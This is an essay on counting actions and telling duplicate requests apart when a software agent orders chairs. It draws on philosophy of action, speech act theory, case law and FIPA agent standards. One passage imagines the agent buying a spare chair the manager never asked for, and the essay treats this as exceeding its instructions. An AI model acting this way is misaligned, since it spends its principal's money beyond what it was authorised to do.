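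For Davidson, the agent acts once. "Sending the order", "causing the first charge" and "causing the second charge" are three descriptions of that act, just as "waking Smith" and "putting Jones to sleep" both describe John's playing. The charges are two events, since they happen at different times, but they are effects of the act, not further acts. We can truthfully say that the agent charged the card twice, even though it acted only once. The act was intentional under the description "ordering a chair" and unintentional under "charging the card twice".

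Goldman's theory is harder to apply, because the number of acts depends on which property we ask about. The sending is one act. Causal generation adds an act for each effect the agent causes, so causing the first charge and causing the second seem to be separate acts. But Goldman treats acts as identical if and only if they have the same agent, property and time. If the property is "charging the card $40" and the time is that of the sending, all three match and there is only one act of charging. If the property is "causing the second charge", it differs from "causing the first charge", because a sending can cause one charge without the other. There are then two acts, in addition to the sending and the act of charging the card twice.

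On the part-whole view, one act consists of the sending and the first charge, and another consists of the same sending and the second charge. The two acts overlap because both include the sending, which is all the agent contributed. We could also treat the sending and both charges as one larger act, so here too the number of acts depends on which whole we choose.

The counts in the table are for a shop that charges for every request it receives. Goldman's count is the number of acts of causing a particular charge, and the part-whole count is the number of acts that each end with a charge.

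| Case | Davidson | Goldman | Part-whole view | Chairs the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Redelivery | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Second order | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Forgotten order | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

No theory's column matches the last one. Davidson's comes closest, because in redelivery the agent acts once and the principal wants one chair. But this match comes from counting how many times the agent sends the request, which gives two for a retry. Goldman's column, counted this way, gives the number of charges on the customer's statement.

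### How people count acts

By 1990, the debate had largely stalled. Ginet wrote that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depended on it, and he thought each theory could find some support in the way people talk. Ulatowski tested the latter claim by asking people.

His participants were 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University in Utah. Each read one of two stories based on Anscombe's example. In both, Smith's job is to pump water to a house, and Jones tells him that somebody has added something to the source. Smith replies that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. In the poison story, the people in the house are healthy and the water kills them. In the other, they have severe infections and the water contains an antibiotic that saves them.

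The participants then said whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the inhabitants, or distinct from it. In the poison story, 61% said they were the same thing, while in the saving story, 87% said they were distinct. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

Smith's movements, knowledge and attitude are alike in the two stories, so Davidson and Goldman would each give the same answer to both. In a journal article, Ulatowski (2012) concluded that no single account fits the way people count acts in every case. He has since developed the idea into a book, *The Identities of Action*. According to *Call*, a notice on the Experimental Philosophy Blog (Bauer 2026), the book's thesis is that bad consequences belong with the act that led to them, while good consequences count as separate.

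The experiment is strong evidence that these students judged the two stories differently, but why they did is less certain. They may have said "the same thing" to say that Smith was to blame, without holding any view about the number of acts. The answer "distinct" fits both Goldman's theory and the part-whole view, so it can't show which of them people prefer. Each story also contains only one occasion of pumping, so Ulatowski didn't test how people count when somebody does the same thing twice.

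If the pattern extended to software, people might count an unwanted second charge as part of what the agent did and an accidental second discount as something separate. That could affect how they judge the agent afterwards. A shop couldn't use the pattern to handle requests, because it has to decide what to do with a second order before anybody knows whether the result is welcome.

### Why a count needs a unit

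Davidson noticed that a test for whether two events are identical doesn't by itself let us count events. Nobody can say how many events have happened since midnight, just as nobody can say how many material objects are in a room, since it's unclear whether a table is one object or whether we should also count its legs and screws. But we can count tables, rings of a bell, or major wars, because each of these terms names a kind of thing and determines where one ends and the next begins.

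Maher uses a joke from Woody Allen's film *Bananas* in which a man says that his parents hit him only once in his childhood, starting in December 1942 and stopping in late spring 1944. The joke depends on a missing unit, because the man is counting beatings and the listener expects him to count blows.

The question "How many times did the agent order the chair?" has the same defect. In redelivery, the agent made one call, the shop received two requests, the bank made two charges and the manager wanted one chair. These numbers don't conflict, because they are counts of different things. A dispute about whether the agent acted once or twice may end when both sides say whether they mean calls, charges or purchases.

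Courts face this problem too. Pfeifer quotes a case from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, in which a woman shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She was sentenced to ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asks how the two possession charges could be separate crimes if they weren't separate actions. One answer is that the court was counting offences, and a single act can meet the definitions of two offences.

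Maher proposes a unit of action that comes closer to what a shop needs. He thinks an action's role under a set of rules distinguishes it from other actions. That role consists of what permits the action and what the action permits or requires. In baseball, only the batter whose turn it is can make a hit, and a hit entitles and obliges that player to run to first base. If a spectator ran onto the field and struck the ball, it wouldn't be a hit, however similar the swing looked.

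A purchase can work the same way. If the office numbers its approved purchases, each approval permits one order. A retry falls under the same approval as the original order, so only the colleague's order, which has its own approval, is another purchase. Maher's idea therefore gives the right number in all four cases, using a fact that neither Davidson nor Goldman includes in a test of identity.

It does so only because the office has already decided that there are two approvals, each covering one chair. The spectator's swing can still break a window, and an order nobody approved can still charge a card. An overseer who counts purchases by approval has to count charges separately to find the duplicates.

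## When do two performances carry out one intention?

Theories of act identity count an order and its retry as two acts, so they cannot show that both belong to one purchase. The intention behind the acts may connect them. In 1983, the linguist Avery Andrews published two sentences that show how an intention can apply either to each of two acts or to both together:

- John knocked on the door intentionally twice.
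- John knocked on the door twice intentionally.

*Knocking Twice Intentionally* (Bobaljik 2017) explains how people usually understand two sentences about John knocking. In the first, John knocked on two occasions and meant to knock each time. In the second, he intended to knock twice and did so.

### Writing the two readings as formulas

Davidson's account of sentences about action makes the difference exact. Ludwig, in *Adverbs of Action and Logical Form*, explains it with a man who cuts a roast carefully, with a knife, at midnight. It follows that he cut the roast with a knife, that he cut it at midnight, and that he cut it. If "cut" and "cut with a knife at midnight" were unrelated verbs, these conclusions wouldn't follow from the form of the sentence, and people would have to learn endlessly many verbs, since there is always another detail to add. Davidson treats the sentence as describing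 an event: there was a cutting of the roast by the man, it was careful, it involved a knife, and it happened at midnight. Each conclusion follows because it only leaves out some of these details.

If verbs describe events, we can count the events and say what each was like. In the formulas below, e is a single event, E is a group of events, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The first simplifies a formula by the linguist Richard Larson, which Bobaljik discusses. The second applies "intentional" to the whole group.

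```
intentionally twice:
    ∃E [ two(E) and ∀e in E: (knocking(e, John, door) and intentional(e)) ]

twice intentionally:
    ∃E [ two(E) and ∀e in E: knocking(e, John, door) and intentional(E) ]
```

In Ludwig's analysis, doing something intentionally requires an intention directed at that very act. So intentional(e) means that John intended e to be a knock on the door, while intentional(E) means that he intended E to be two knocks.

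Bobaljik gives an example in which only the first reading is true. Contestants who have been drinking must cross a coloured checkerboard on a pitching ship, stepping on each square exactly once. Jen always steps on the square she aims for, but she forgets that she has already stepped on the green one and steps on it again. She stepped on it intentionally twice, since neither step was a slip, but she did not step on it twice intentionally, because she meant to step on it only once.

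The forgotten order has the same structure. The agent means to order a chair each time, but never means to order two. "The agent ordered a chair intentionally twice" is true, but "the agent ordered a chair twice intentionally" is false.

Word order alone doesn't reliably show which reading a speaker intends. Bobaljik cites a report that officers fired Tasers "exactly twice intentionally and once due to a malfunction". On the usual reading of "twice intentionally", this would be a contradiction, because the officers fired three times. It makes sense only if two of the shots were each intentional. Bobaljik concludes that emphasis also affects the meaning. Someone who reads "ordered twice intentionally" in a log therefore can't be sure whether the agent planned two orders.

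The formulas also fail to distinguish some of the chair cases. If the manager asks for two chairs at the start, the agent orders twice intentionally. But if the manager asks for one chair and a colleague asks for another a minute later, the agent intends one order and then another, and no single intention covers both. This case fits the first formula even though the office now wants two chairs. The forgotten order and a retry fit it too. To separate these cases, we need to know whether the later order served an intention that the agent had not yet fulfilled.

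### Goals that last until the agent achieves them

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) proposed conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for such conditions with a household robot called Bobby, modelled on one in the earlier paper. Bobby sets out to buy beer, abandons the errand when somebody asks it to clean, then abandons the cleaning when somebody else wants a car cleared of snow, and so never finishes anything.

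Cohen and Levesque's remedy is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which in plainer notation is:

```
x has a persistent goal that p   if and only if
    1. x has chosen that p will become true later
    2. x believes that p is not true now
    3. before x gives up this choice, x will believe either
       that p is true or that p will never be true
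```

According to Creel's master's thesis (2005), Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for building artificial agents, so we can apply it to software without deciding whether a language model really has intentions.

Let p be "the shop has an order for the manager's chair". The agent calls the shop at 10:02 and gets a timeout. It has no good reason to believe that p is true, or that p will never be true, so by condition 3 it must keep the goal. If it calls again at 10:03, the second call serves the same goal as the first. Creel gives the similar example of a climber who jumps for a ledge, lands back on the ground and jumps again with the original intention intact.

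Now suppose the shop confirms the order. The agent then believes p, so condition 2 fails and the goal ends. If a colleague later asks for a chair, ordering it cannot serve the old goal, because p is already true. The agent needs a new goal, such as "the shop has an order for the colleague's chair".

After a timeout, the agent no longer strictly meets condition 2, so it doesn't fully meet the definition. The climber can see that the jump failed, but the agent doesn't know whether the shop has the order, so it shouldn't believe that there is none. Condition 3 still prevents it from giving up. The definition explains why a retry belongs to the first purchase, but it doesn't show that a retry is safe.

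Cohen and Levesque's original theory defined intending an action as a kind of persistent goal to have done it. Munindar Singh objected that nobody could then intend the same action twice in a row. An agent that has just ordered a chair believes it has just done so, and condition 2 rules out having that as a goal. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of an outcome, and the outcome can change. A lumberjack makes each chop to get a deeper cut than the last. Someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn the people within earshot now. On this account, the agent can intend to order another chair if the outcome it wants is a second chair.

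van Zee and colleagues distinguish repeated actions in another way. They store each intention as an action paired with a time, so ordering a chair at 10:02 and ordering one at 10:03 are different intentions. The pairs are useful for scheduling, which is what they are for, but they separate a retry from its first attempt just as they separate the colleague's order from the manager's. The time identifies an attempt, and the agent still needs the goal to identify the operation.

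### Why the goal must include a number

If the agent's goal is that "a chair is on order", the goal is also met when two chairs are on order, so a duplicate order isn't an error under the definition. For the duplicate to count as an error, the goal has to specify how many chairs should be on order.

| Goal | One chair on order | Two chairs on order |
|---|---|---|
| At least one chair | Achieved | Achieved |
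| Exactly one chair | Achieved | Missed |
| Exactly two chairs | Not yet achieved | Achieved |

An exact number is still not enough if the agent drops the goal too soon. If it does so when the shop confirms a retry, a late first order can still bring a second chair. Creel distinguishes achievement goals, which aim at something not yet true, from maintenance goals. Getting a chair on order is an achievement goal, but keeping the number at one is a maintenance goal, which the agent needs to hold as long as a late order could still arrive.

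Whether an agent keeps a persistent goal depends on what it believes, which may be false. If the shop wrongly confirms an order that it never recorded, the agent drops the goal and the office gets no chair. If an out-of-date list convinces the agent that the order failed, it keeps the goal and orders again. Those two orders bring two chairs but carry out one intention, because the agent was trying to get only one chair and wrongly believed the first order had failed.

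Lost memory is harder to describe. In the forgotten order, the agent drops its goal when the shop confirms the purchase, then adopts the goal again after losing the record. It has held a goal with the same content twice, and the definition has no rule for whether this was one goal or two. The question doesn't arise in Cohen and Levesque's theory, which assumes that agents always know which basic actions they have performed. Creel states this assumption formally: an agent has done an action exactly when it believes it has. An agent that can lose part of its history doesn't satisfy the assumption.

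A more specific goal helps distinguish a duplicate order from a new one. Suppose the goal is that the one chair the manager requested on Tuesday morning is on order. This is already true when the agent resumes the task, whatever the agent believes. Both orders are then for the same chair, and the second is a duplicate. With the vaguer goal "order a chair now", each order would achieve something new.

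### The shopping list and the detective's list

Anscombe compares a shopper's list of what to buy with the list made by a detective who follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has to correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, the error is in what the shopper bought. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes the phrase Anscombe borrows from Aristotle for the shopper's error, "the mistake is in the performance".

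An agent's purchase can involve both kinds of list. The manager's request is the shopping list, the shop's orders are the basket, and the agent's log is the detective's list. Comparing all three shows what needs correcting.

| Manager's request | Shop's orders | Agent's log | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Performance |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Record |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Both |

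In the first row, the log is accurate but the office has one chair too many, so somebody must cancel an order or return a chair. In the second, cancelling an order because the log shows two orders would leave the office with no chair. Double delivery produces the third when the agent sees only one success and reports it. The last can occur when a service wrongly suppresses the colleague's order and returns the first confirmation again.

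No one can tell from a log alone that the agent ordered too much. Anscombe observes that a description of what a man is doing is often also a true description of what he intends. Someone who watched a shopper put two identical chairs in a trolley would normally be right to conclude that the shopper wanted two, but a forgetful shopper who wanted only one would look the same.

For the second chair to count as an error, the shopping list must set a maximum. "Chair" usually means one chair, but only by custom, and a shopper who finds "milk" on a list may reasonably buy two cartons. The list also needs a starting point for the count, because a chair the office ordered last week may or may not be the one the manager has in mind today. If "chair" appears twice, the entries must differ, such as by the name of the person who will use each chair. Otherwise, the shopper can't tell two requests from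 one copied by accident.

Even a complete list doesn't show that one of two identical chairs is the wrong one, because either would have been correct without the other. After a late request, the shop could cancel either the original order or the retry, and the office would end up with what it wanted.

### Plans that call for the same act twice

Some intentions require several similar acts. Suppose a courier has agreed to press the office doorbell twice to announce a delivery. Both presses carry out one intention, so a bell that ignored the second as an accidental repeat would spoil the signal. If the courier instead meant to press once, heard nothing and pressed again, the second press was a retry. The two cases could sound the same, and only the courier's plan would distinguish them.

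Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how one intention can govern many acts over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman gives intentions about the future two main functions. They settle a question, so a person who has chosen Daytona Beach for a holiday can stop thinking about Poughkeepsie, and they coordinate other plans, because the person can now book a hotel. Both functions require the intention to be fairly stable.

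The forgotten order is a failure of the first function. The agent had settled whether to buy a chair, then decided the question again as if it were open. In the courier's case, nothing is decided twice. The plan included both presses before the first one, and pressing only once would leave it unfinished.

Checking whether an agent's intended actions are compatible can sometimes expose a duplicate. Van Zee and colleagues require an agent to believe that it can carry out all its intended actions together. In their example, Bobby has enough money to buy groceries or cleaning equipment but not both, so it can't coherently intend both purchases. An agent with $50 left would have to reject a plan to buy two $40 chairs for the same reason. But this check would miss any duplicate that the office could afford, and it works only if the agent knows that the first chair still has to be paid for.

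Bratman also recognises policies, which are general intentions that people carry out repeatedly, such as exercising once a week. An office might have a policy of ordering one chair for every new employee. The policy sets no total, so anyone checking for duplicates has to count the chairs for each employee. The wording can still leave it unclear whether the stated number is a maximum. A second workout in the same week may be welcome, but a second chair for the same employee probably isn't.

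Some philosophers think Bratman separates intending from acting too sharply. On their view, deciding to make an omelette, buying the milk and breaking the eggs are all phases of one activity. A person can likewise be writing a letter while taking a break to cook a snack, because the intention to write it connects the parts. This describes a retry well, since the agent is still buying the manager's chair while it waits for a reply and when it calls again. But if the colleague's request arrives during the wait, the agent is buying two chairs at once, and knowing that a purchase is in progress doesn't settle which purchase a new call belongs to.

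### A fresh impulse

American law has a test for separating similar acts that follow each other closely. In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a man who had sold ten grains of morphine to a buyer and eight more grains to the same buyer the next day. The buyer had paid for the second amount shortly after receiving the first. The seller argued that the sales formed a single continuing offence. The number mattered, because the trial court had imposed five years in prison and a $2,000 fine on each of three counts, with the prison terms to run one after another. (The third count concerned the second sale again, under another section of the law.)

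The Court decided that the sales were separate because the first had ended and the second was "not the result of the original impulse, but of a fresh one". The word "impulse" comes from a passage in *Wharton's Criminal Law* that the Court quotes. Under Wharton's rule, a single impulse supports only one indictment, however long the action continues, while separate impulses support several, even if they contribute to one course of action.

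The Court immediately explained the fresh impulse as "a new bargain", although "impulse" suggests something in the seller's mind. It could identify the bargain from observable evidence, since the buyer had paid again after the first delivery. This test works well when a colleague asks for a chair after the agent has bought the manager's, because there is a new request and a new sale.

The test is harder to apply to the other ways of ordering twice. After a timeout, the agent does not know whether the first order went through, whereas the Court knew that the first sale was complete. A retry comes from the original impulse, yet the shop may treat it as a new bargain and charge again. If the agent forgets that it has already ordered, it makes a fresh decision and the shop makes a fresh sale, so there are two purchases under the test although the manager wanted one. And if the manager asks for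 two chairs at once but the agent orders them separately, there is arguably one impulse and two bargains.

Besides impulse, the Court considers whether the law prohibits individual acts or the course of action they make up, a test it quotes from a note in Wharton's book. The narcotics law punished any sale that broke its rules, not the business of selling. The Court compared this with an earlier case in which someone cut open several mail bags in one continuous transaction. Each bag was a separate offence because the law protected every bag. In another case, a man living with more than one woman committed one offence because the law was aimed at a continuing state of affairs.

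The mail-bag case shows that a thief who decides once to rob a whole pile of bags may still commit an offence with each bag, because the legislature made the bag the unit of the offence. An office likewise sets a unit when it approves purchases. If approval 17 covers one chair, a second chair exceeds it, whether the agent ordered it on the original impulse or a new one.

### Whose intention sets the number?

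The agent that places the order and the manager who wants the chair may intend different numbers of chairs. Suppose the manager asks for one chair, but the agent reads that this model of chair often arrives damaged, decides that a spare would be sensible and places two orders. It has ordered twice intentionally, in the sense of the second formula, and its plan has succeeded. The second order is not a duplicate relative to the agent's intention, but it results in one more chair than the manager intended.

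| What happened | Chairs the agent intended | Chairs the principal wanted | Chairs ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forgot its first order | 1, on each of two occasions | 1 | 2 |
| The agent decided to add a spare | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent mistook a request for a second chair for a reminder | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ludwig's analysis helps distinguish the manager's intention from the agent's. If one person directs another to cut a roast, the first causes the cutting but does not do it. An act is intentional only if the person performing it has the right intention at the time. So the agent's second order can be intentional even if the manager wanted only one chair, and the agent's decision to buy a spare doesn't mean the manager wanted it.

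The principal's intention should determine what counts as a duplicate, because the agent is spending the office's money on the office's behalf. The unwanted chair costs the same whether the agent forgot the first order or deliberately placed a second. The agent's intention still helps explain what went wrong. Better records would prevent a repeat order caused by forgetting, but not a deliberate spare, because the agent that ordered the spare remembered the first order and exceeded its instructions.

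Cohen and Levesque's theory can connect the two intentions because it allows one agent to hold an intention relative to what it believes another agent intends. The shopping agent would then aim to order one chair because it believes the manager wants one, and would have no reason to continue if it learned that the manager had changed their mind. If it were wrong about how many chairs the manager wants, it would aim to order the wrong number, as in the last row of the table, where it misses the second chair.

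The principal's intention may be indefinite. A manager who asks for "a chair" may never have considered whether a second would be useful. If two arrive and the manager keeps both, that is a new decision about a chair the office already has. It doesn't show that the second order carried out the original request.

Sometimes no one person intends the total. If the manager and the colleague each ask the agent for a chair, the agent should order two, even though neither person asked for two. Before placing the second order, the agent might ask the manager, "Did you want two chairs?" The manager would truthfully answer, "No, just one," and if the agent then skipped the order, the colleague would get no chair.

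## When is a repeated instruction a second instruction?

An agent learns what its principal wants mostly from instructions, which are sometimes repeated. If a manager writes "Order a chair" at ten o'clock and again at twenty past, the second message may be a reminder about the first chair or a request for another. A shop faces a similar question when an agent sends it two identical orders. Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, studies what people do by speaking, including what makes an utterance a request.

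### What people do by speaking

The British philosopher J. L. Austin set out speech act theory in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. The course handout *Speech acts* (2018) defines the three kinds of act he distinguished. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does by means of those words, such as requesting or warning. The perlocutionary act is affecting the hearer, for example by persuading or annoying them. The words alone may not reveal the illocutionary act. *Speech Acts* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

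When the manager writes "Order a chair" twice, the words and their meaning are the same both times, but the agent doesn't know whether the second message is a reminder of the earlier request or a new one.

The philosopher John Searle sorted illocutionary acts into five classes. Assertives describe how things are, directives try to get the hearer to do something, commissives commit the speaker to doing something, expressives convey a feeling, and declarations change a situation by announcing the change. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle compares an assertive to the detective's list in Anscombe's example, because it should match the facts. He compares a directive to the shopping list, because the hearer should act to match it.

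The agent's call to the shop is an attempt to get a chair, so we can treat it as a directive, but the comparison is imperfect. In Searle's account, speakers intend their hearers to recognise what they are trying to do, whereas the shop's server doesn't recognise intentions and just runs the code for "place order". Some calls are also closer to declarations, because under the shop's rules a valid call creates an order at once, much as an umpire's call puts a baseball runner out. Still, the service's designers have to decide how it should treat a repeated request, and they can ask what a sensible hearer would do.

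Searle's theory gives a clear account of redelivery. Searle (1965) argues in *What is a Speech Act?* that the basic unit of communication is the act of producing a sentence, not the sentence itself. If we learned that water erosion had made the marks on a Mayan stone, we would stop trying to decipher them. Likewise, when the network copies the agent's order, nobody has produced the copy to ask for anything, so the agent has made only one request even though the shop receives two messages.

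In a retry, the agent produces a second message, so by this standard it makes two requests, although both are for the same chair. Conversely, Searle allows a single promise to cover a series of acts, and a single order can ask for two chairs, so the number of requests doesn't determine the number of chairs.

### A request needs a point

Searle's paper lists the conditions for making a promise properly and then extends them to orders. Someone who gives an order should have authority over the hearer and want the hearer to do the act, and the utterance should be an attempt to bring the act about. Requests, like many other kinds of speech act, must also have a point, so it must not be obvious to both speaker and hearer that the hearer is already doing the act or is about to do it.

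Hearers rely on this condition to interpret what people say. In Searle's example, a public speaker says, "Look here, Smith, pay attention." The audience will assume that Smith has not been paying attention, or at least that he might not have been, because otherwise the speaker would have no reason to ask.

The agent can reason the same way about the manager's second message. If the manager already takes it for granted that the agent is buying the chair, asking again for that chair would be pointless, so the agent should look for another purpose the message could serve.

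| Reading | What gives the second message a point | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The manager doubts that the agent has ordered the chair | Make sure that one chair is on order, and tell the manager |
| Correction | The manager thinks the agent misunderstood | Replace the wrong order with the right one |
| Second order | The manager wants another chair | Order another chair |

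The condition requires it to be obvious to both sides that the shop has the first order. If the shop's reply is lost, this is obvious only to the shop. The agent has no confirmation, so it still has a reason to ask again for the same chair. If the agent has received confirmation, asking again for that chair would be pointless, so a repeated request is more likely to be an order for a second one.

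The shop would need to know whether its confirmation arrived, but it usually knows only that it sent one. Even a confirmation that arrived can mislead the shop, as in the case of the forgotten order, where the agent received the confirmation and then lost the record. A shop that reasoned well from Searle's condition would mistakenly conclude that the agent wanted a second chair.

The inference is also weaker for software than for people. Searle regards the condition as an instance of a principle of least effort, by which people try to achieve as much as they can with as little speech as possible. A person who takes the trouble to repeat a request probably has a reason, but a program can resend one with almost no effort, and its developer may have set it to do so after every timeout.

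### The cues that decide

People seldom have to rely on this reasoning alone, because the situation and the wording usually help.

| Cue | Suggests a reminder | Suggests a second order |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the first request | The agent hasn't replied | The agent has reported that the chair is on order |
| Choice of words | "Order the chair", "I asked you to order a chair" | "Order another chair", "one more, please" |
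| Speaker | The same person, who needs one chair | A colleague who also needs a chair |
| Details | The same desk or room | A different desk or room |

"The chair" suggests a chair the manager and agent have already discussed, while "a chair" often introduces a new one. But people also say "a chair" when they repeat an instruction word for word, so this cue is weak.

When an instruction is repeated with a changed detail, it may correct the first instruction or add a second one. Suppose the manager writes "Order a chair" and then "Order a blue chair". If the agent hasn't bought anything yet, the second message is probably a correction, and one blue chair will satisfy the manager. If the agent has already reported buying a black chair, the manager may want to exchange it or may want a blue one as well. The agent should ask which, especially if the shop doesn't accept returns.

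Whether a repeated instruction is a second instruction also depends on the sender's authority. Searle observes that a general who asks a private to clean a room is probably giving an order, but a private who asks a general can only be making a suggestion or a request. If a colleague who may not approve purchases writes "Order a chair", the agent should not treat the message as a second order from the office. The colleague may be passing on the manager's reminder, or asking for a chair that the manager still has to approve.

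Most of these cues disappear when the agent turns the instruction into a tool call. Searle lists the devices English speakers use to show what kind of act they are performing, including stress, intonation, word order and phrases such as "I promise". An order form with fields for product, price and address has no place for "another" or "as I asked before".

The agent can't make up for this just by intending the second call as a repeat. Searle imagines an American soldier, captured by Italian troops, who wants them to take him for a German officer. He recites the only German he knows, a line of poetry asking whether the hearer knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. He hopes the troops will think he is saying that he is a German officer, but he doesn't mean that by the line, because what people can mean depends partly on the conventions for their words. An agent that sends "one chair, $40"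 and hopes the shop will add "unless you already have my order" has the same problem. An idempotency key gives the agent a conventional way to express that condition.

### Obeying one order and not another

In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle argues that obeying an order takes more than doing what it describes. Suppose someone orders you to leave the room. You reply that you were about to leave anyway and would never leave because of the order, and then you go. You haven't disobeyed, but you haven't really obeyed either, because the order played no part in your leaving. Searle concludes that the content of an order refers to the order itself:

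```
the hearer obeys order m   if and only if
    1. the hearer does what m describes, and
    2. the hearer does it because of m
```

Two orders with the same wording therefore have different conditions for obedience. To obey each of the manager's messages, the agent must order a chair because of that particular message.

If the agent buys a chair at 10:05 and m2 arrives at 10:20, the purchase can't have happened because of m2. If m2 is a new order, the agent can obey it only by buying another chair. But if both messages arrive before the agent acts, it could buy a single chair because of both. Searle's claim therefore shows that two identical orders can require two acts, not that they always do.

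It also doesn't show whether m2 is a new order. If the manager sent m2 as a reminder, the proper response is "I've already ordered it", and buying a second chair to obey m2 would be a mistake. We have to identify the order before we can apply the condition.

An idempotency key shows which order the caller believes a message belongs to. The service's rule is also stricter than Searle's, because one purchase can't satisfy two different keys, even if the requests arrive together.

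### Repeating a fact and repeating a command

Repeating a statement usually does less than repeating a command. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker models a conversation by its common ground, which is everything the participants take for granted. We can represent the common ground by the set C of possible situations that are compatible with it. If someone asserts p and the others accept it, they discard every situation in which p is false, leaving those that belong to both C and p. Asserting p again changes nothing:

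```
after the first assertion:     C ∩ p
after the second assertion:    (C ∩ p) ∩ p  =  C ∩ p
```

Mathematicians call intersection idempotent for this reason, and engineers use the word in nearly the same sense. If the agent tells the manager twice that a chair is on order, the manager learns nothing more about the chair from the second message, but might wonder why the agent repeated itself. Repeated statements about events can still be ambiguous. Someone who hears "A chair arrived" in the morning and again in the afternoon may reasonably ask whether one chair arrived or two.

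Commands need a different model because they change what someone is supposed to do. The linguist Paul Portner proposes that each participant in a conversation has a To-Do List. Charlow explains in *Restricting and embedding imperatives* that, on this view, an imperative such as "Shut the window!" adds its content to the hearer's list.

Portner's list is a set, so it contains each item at most once. If the manager says "Order a chair" and a colleague then says the same, the agent's list has one entry for both instructions. Nothing on the list shows that two people asked, so the colleague may get no chair.

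Suppose we allow repeats in the list, so that it contains "order a chair" twice. In Portner's model, each entry is a property that the hearer is supposed to have. An agent that has ordered one chair has the property of having ordered a chair, so one purchase still makes both entries true. We therefore also need a rule that each entry requires its own purchase. Searle's self-reference would make the entries different, as "order a chair because of m1" and "order a chair because of m2", but one purchase could still satisfy both without that rule.

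The next table compares the two kinds of list, assuming that the agent buys one chair for each entry and then crosses the entry off.

| What happened | Chairs with a set | Chairs with a list that counts repeats | Chairs wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager and a colleague both ask, then the agent buys | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The manager asks, the agent buys, then a colleague asks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The manager asks and sends a reminder, then the agent buys | 1 | 2 | 1 |
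| The manager asks, the agent buys, then the manager sends a reminder | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the agent stores pending requests as a set, the number of chairs it buys depends on how quickly it works. Two identical requests that arrive before the purchase are merged, but one that arrives afterwards is treated as new. Counting repeats removes this dependence on timing, but then the agent buys another chair for every reminder.

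The list should have a label for each thing that somebody wants, and the label should remain after the agent crosses off the entry. A reminder can then refer to the old label, while a new request gets a new one. The agent still needs the cues above or an answer from the manager to decide which label each message should carry.

### A standard language for software agents

Engineers have tried to build speech act theory into software. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an organisation of companies and universities, published standards to let agents from different developers communicate. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 kinds of message, such as "inform", "request", "agree" and "cancel". Each definition gives the conditions under which an agent may send the message and the result the message is meant to produce.

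The following definition of a request from agent i to agent j to do a uses plainer notation and omits one clause about conditions that the action a itself may place on i's state of mind.

```
conditions:       i believes that j is the one who can do a
                  i does not believe that j already intends to do a
hoped-for result: j has done a
```

The second condition resembles Searle's rule against pointless requests. In an annex to the same document, the condition instead requires *i* to believe that *j* does not have *a* as a persistent goal, in roughly Cohen and Levesque's sense. The two versions give different results for a retry.

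| What the agent believes after its first order | May it ask again under the main definition? | Under the annex? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is going to supply the chair | No | No |
| The shop is not going to supply the chair | Yes | Yes |
| It has no belief either way | Yes | No |

After the timeout in the last row, the main definition lets the agent ask again because it doesn't believe that the shop is already dealing with the order. The annex doesn't, because the agent has no grounds to believe that the shop isn't dealing with it. Neither version protects the office from a duplicate if the agent asks again and the first order was only slow.

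The first row causes a problem when the agent wants to place a second order. Suppose the shop has accepted the manager's order but hasn't supplied the chair, and the agent now wants an identical chair for the colleague. If a is just "supply a chair", the agent believes the shop already intends to do a, so both versions forbid the request. The agent has to describe the second chair differently, for example by naming the colleague. FIPA's example avoids the problem because it is about delivering a particular box, "box017".

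FIPA's messages can also carry labels, which the *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines. All the messages in one exchange share a conversation identifier, which must be globally unique. A sender can also put a label in a message's "reply-with" field, and the receiver copies it into the "in-reply-to" field of its answer. In an example from the library, one agent asks another to deliver a box and labels the request "order567". The other agrees and adds that order567 has low priority.

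These labels help an agent match each answer to its request, even if two requests have the same content. The message standard has no rule that a receiver should carry out a request only once per label, so the labels are not idempotency keys. The developers of two agents could agree on such a rule themselves.

Labels are also useful for withdrawing a request. In FIPA's definition, a sender cancels by telling the receiver that it no longer intends the receiver to do a certain action. Suppose the agent has ordered identical chairs for the manager and the colleague, and the colleague no longer needs one. If the agent cancels "supply a chair", it tells the shop that it no longer intends the shop to supply any chair, which is false. A cancellation that refers to the conversation about the colleague's chair does not affect the manager's order.

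FIPA also defines a "request-whenever" message, in which one agent asks another to act each time a condition becomes true, for example to report whenever the price of a product rises above 50. This single instruction calls for any number of acts, and the condition determines when each one is due.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

Critics object that FIPA's definitions depend on mental states that no outsider can observe. Suppose two agents each send a second order for a chair. One doesn't know whether the first order arrived, while the other believes the shop is already dealing with it and asks again anyway. Under FIPA's main definition, only the first agent follows the standard, but both agents send the same message.

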